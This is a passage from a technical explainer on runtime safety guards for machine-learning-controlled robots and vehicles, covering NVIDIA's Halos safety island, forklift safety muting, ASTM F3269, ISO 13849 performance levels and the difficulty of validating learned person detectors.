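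- Memory: a programming fault in the policy could overwrite the cart's switching distance, changing 2.1 m to 0.2 m.

Separate hardware removes these connections but costs more and takes up space. Virtual machines, which divide one computer into isolated software environments, can protect the guard's memory and reserve processor time for it, but they still share a chip and power supply and depend on the program that isolates them.

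### NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics

Halos for Robotics, which NVIDIA launched in 2026, is an industrial attempt at such separation. NVIDIA says its IGX Thor computer has a "safety island" that is physically isolated from the processors that run AI models and has its own power, clocks, and inputs and outputs. It does not say whether the island has separate memory. According to the company, the computer can also test its own logic and memory circuits for hidden faults.

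One Halos application uses fixed cameras to watch robots from outside. AI software locates people and vehicles in the images, and a simple program on the safety island decides whether to slow the robot, stop it, or temporarily switch off its onboard safety functions.

The muting is meant for forklifts that load lorry trailers. Their onboard sensors often mistake the trailer's walls or cargo for obstacles, so the forklift crawls or stops. If the cameras show that the forklift is inside the trailer and nobody is in the loading area, the program mutes the onboard functions. It reactivates them when someone enters the area.

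A separate monitor checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike those in the AI model's training data, for example after a light has failed. When it detects a problem, the forklift falls back to its onboard safety functions, so a false alarm only makes it work more slowly. A missed problem is more dangerous because it can leave the safety functions muted while a person walks in.

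Muting the forklift's onboard safety functions leaves only the cameras to protect workers. Suppose the cameras miss one worker in 1,000, and the onboard functions fail to stop the forklift in one of 10,000 cases. If both are active and fail independently, a worker is unprotected in one of 10 million cases. With the onboard functions muted, this rises to one in 1,000. The monitor for unfamiliar images does not solve this, because the AI model can also miss someone in an image that looks ordinary.

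NVIDIA reports that the German inspection company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the trailer concept, but gives no figures for missed workers or false alarms.

The software discards camera events that arrive late, so that its decisions rest on current information. Muting must still end if the discarded event was a worker entering the area. One solution is to make the permission to mute expire after, say, half a second unless a fresh message renews it. At 2 m/s, the forklift would travel up to 1 m before the permission expired, so the boundary of the monitored area would have to be at least 1 m farther away.

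NVIDIA also runs an accredited laboratory that inspects how customers have built Halos into their products. The laboratory's certificate does not replace final certification by an outside agency, which matters because NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the products it inspects.

### What standards require of the guard

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, describes almost the same architecture for unmanned aircraft. It allows an aircraft to use a function that nobody has developed to accepted aviation standards, including one based on machine learning. The parts that guard this function must be "assured", which means that sufficient evidence shows an acceptable level of rigour. Applied to the cart, some of its requirements would mean the following:

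| Requirement | Meaning for the cart |
|---|---|
| Account for every delay from sensor input to the end of the recovery | Include the sensor and brake delays in the switching distance |
| Operate only where both a monitor and a recovery function work | Stay off wet floors if the braking calculation holds only for dry ones |
| Detect and handle failures of the guarding parts | Stop if the scanner fails |
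| Have the recovery function's output ready when the monitor selects it | Keep a brake command ready in every cycle |
| Avoid harmful jolts when switching | Brake without throwing off the load |

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe the thinking behind the revised standard in *ASTM F3269*. The monitor and the backup need the same level of assurance that the policy would have needed without them. If a failure of the policy could be catastrophic, developers must build both to the strictest level, even though the policy itself can remain unverified.

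The requirement to have the recovery function ready does not specify a test interval, so designers have to calculate one. F3269 only recommends an acceptable false-alarm rate, but the MCAS accidents give designers good reason to treat that recommendation as a requirement.

ISO 13849 defines performance levels for the safety controls of industrial machines, from a to e. Level e, the strictest, has a limit of one dangerous failure per 10 million hours on average. The limit for level d, which is Digit's level, is ten times higher. These rates suit parts that wear out or break at random. A neural network that cannot recognise a crouching worker will fail whenever one appears, so its failure rate depends on how often workers crouch.

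ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to address AI in safety functions, but NVIDIA, which helps lead the work, still described it as "upcoming" when launching Halos.

### Whether the guard may use machine learning

F3269 does not forbid a learned monitor or backup, but developers would have to assure it to the same level as any other guard. Learned components are difficult to assure to that level, which is the main reason for having a guard.

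European law does not forbid it either. The EU Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive in January 2027, requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". The wording is unclear about whether this covers networks that no longer change after training, as most networks on robots today do not.

Aviation guidance is at an earlier stage. In 2024, the European regulator EASA published a concept paper on machine learning that assists people or works with them, and the FAA published a roadmap for AI safety. Neither document is binding.

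Manufacturers are already planning to use learned components for safety. Agility Robotics, whose next Digit robot will detect people with AI software, wants standards to require measurements of detection performance and continued monitoring after deployment. This monitoring can show that a model has become less accurate, for example because workers have new uniforms, but only after the robot has started work.

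Measuring a person detector's performance well enough before deployment is difficult. Suppose a robot meets ten people an hour, each missed person counts as a dangerous failure, and the limit is one such failure per million hours. The detector can then miss at most one person in 10 million. To demonstrate this with 95% confidence, testers would need about 30 million encounters without a miss.

Designers can avoid this requirement by limiting what the learned detector can do. On the cart, it could trigger earlier braking when it recognises a person far away, but never cancel a stop the distance scanner triggered. The proof for the scanner and the brakes would then hold even if the detector missed everyone, although false detections would cause more needless stops.
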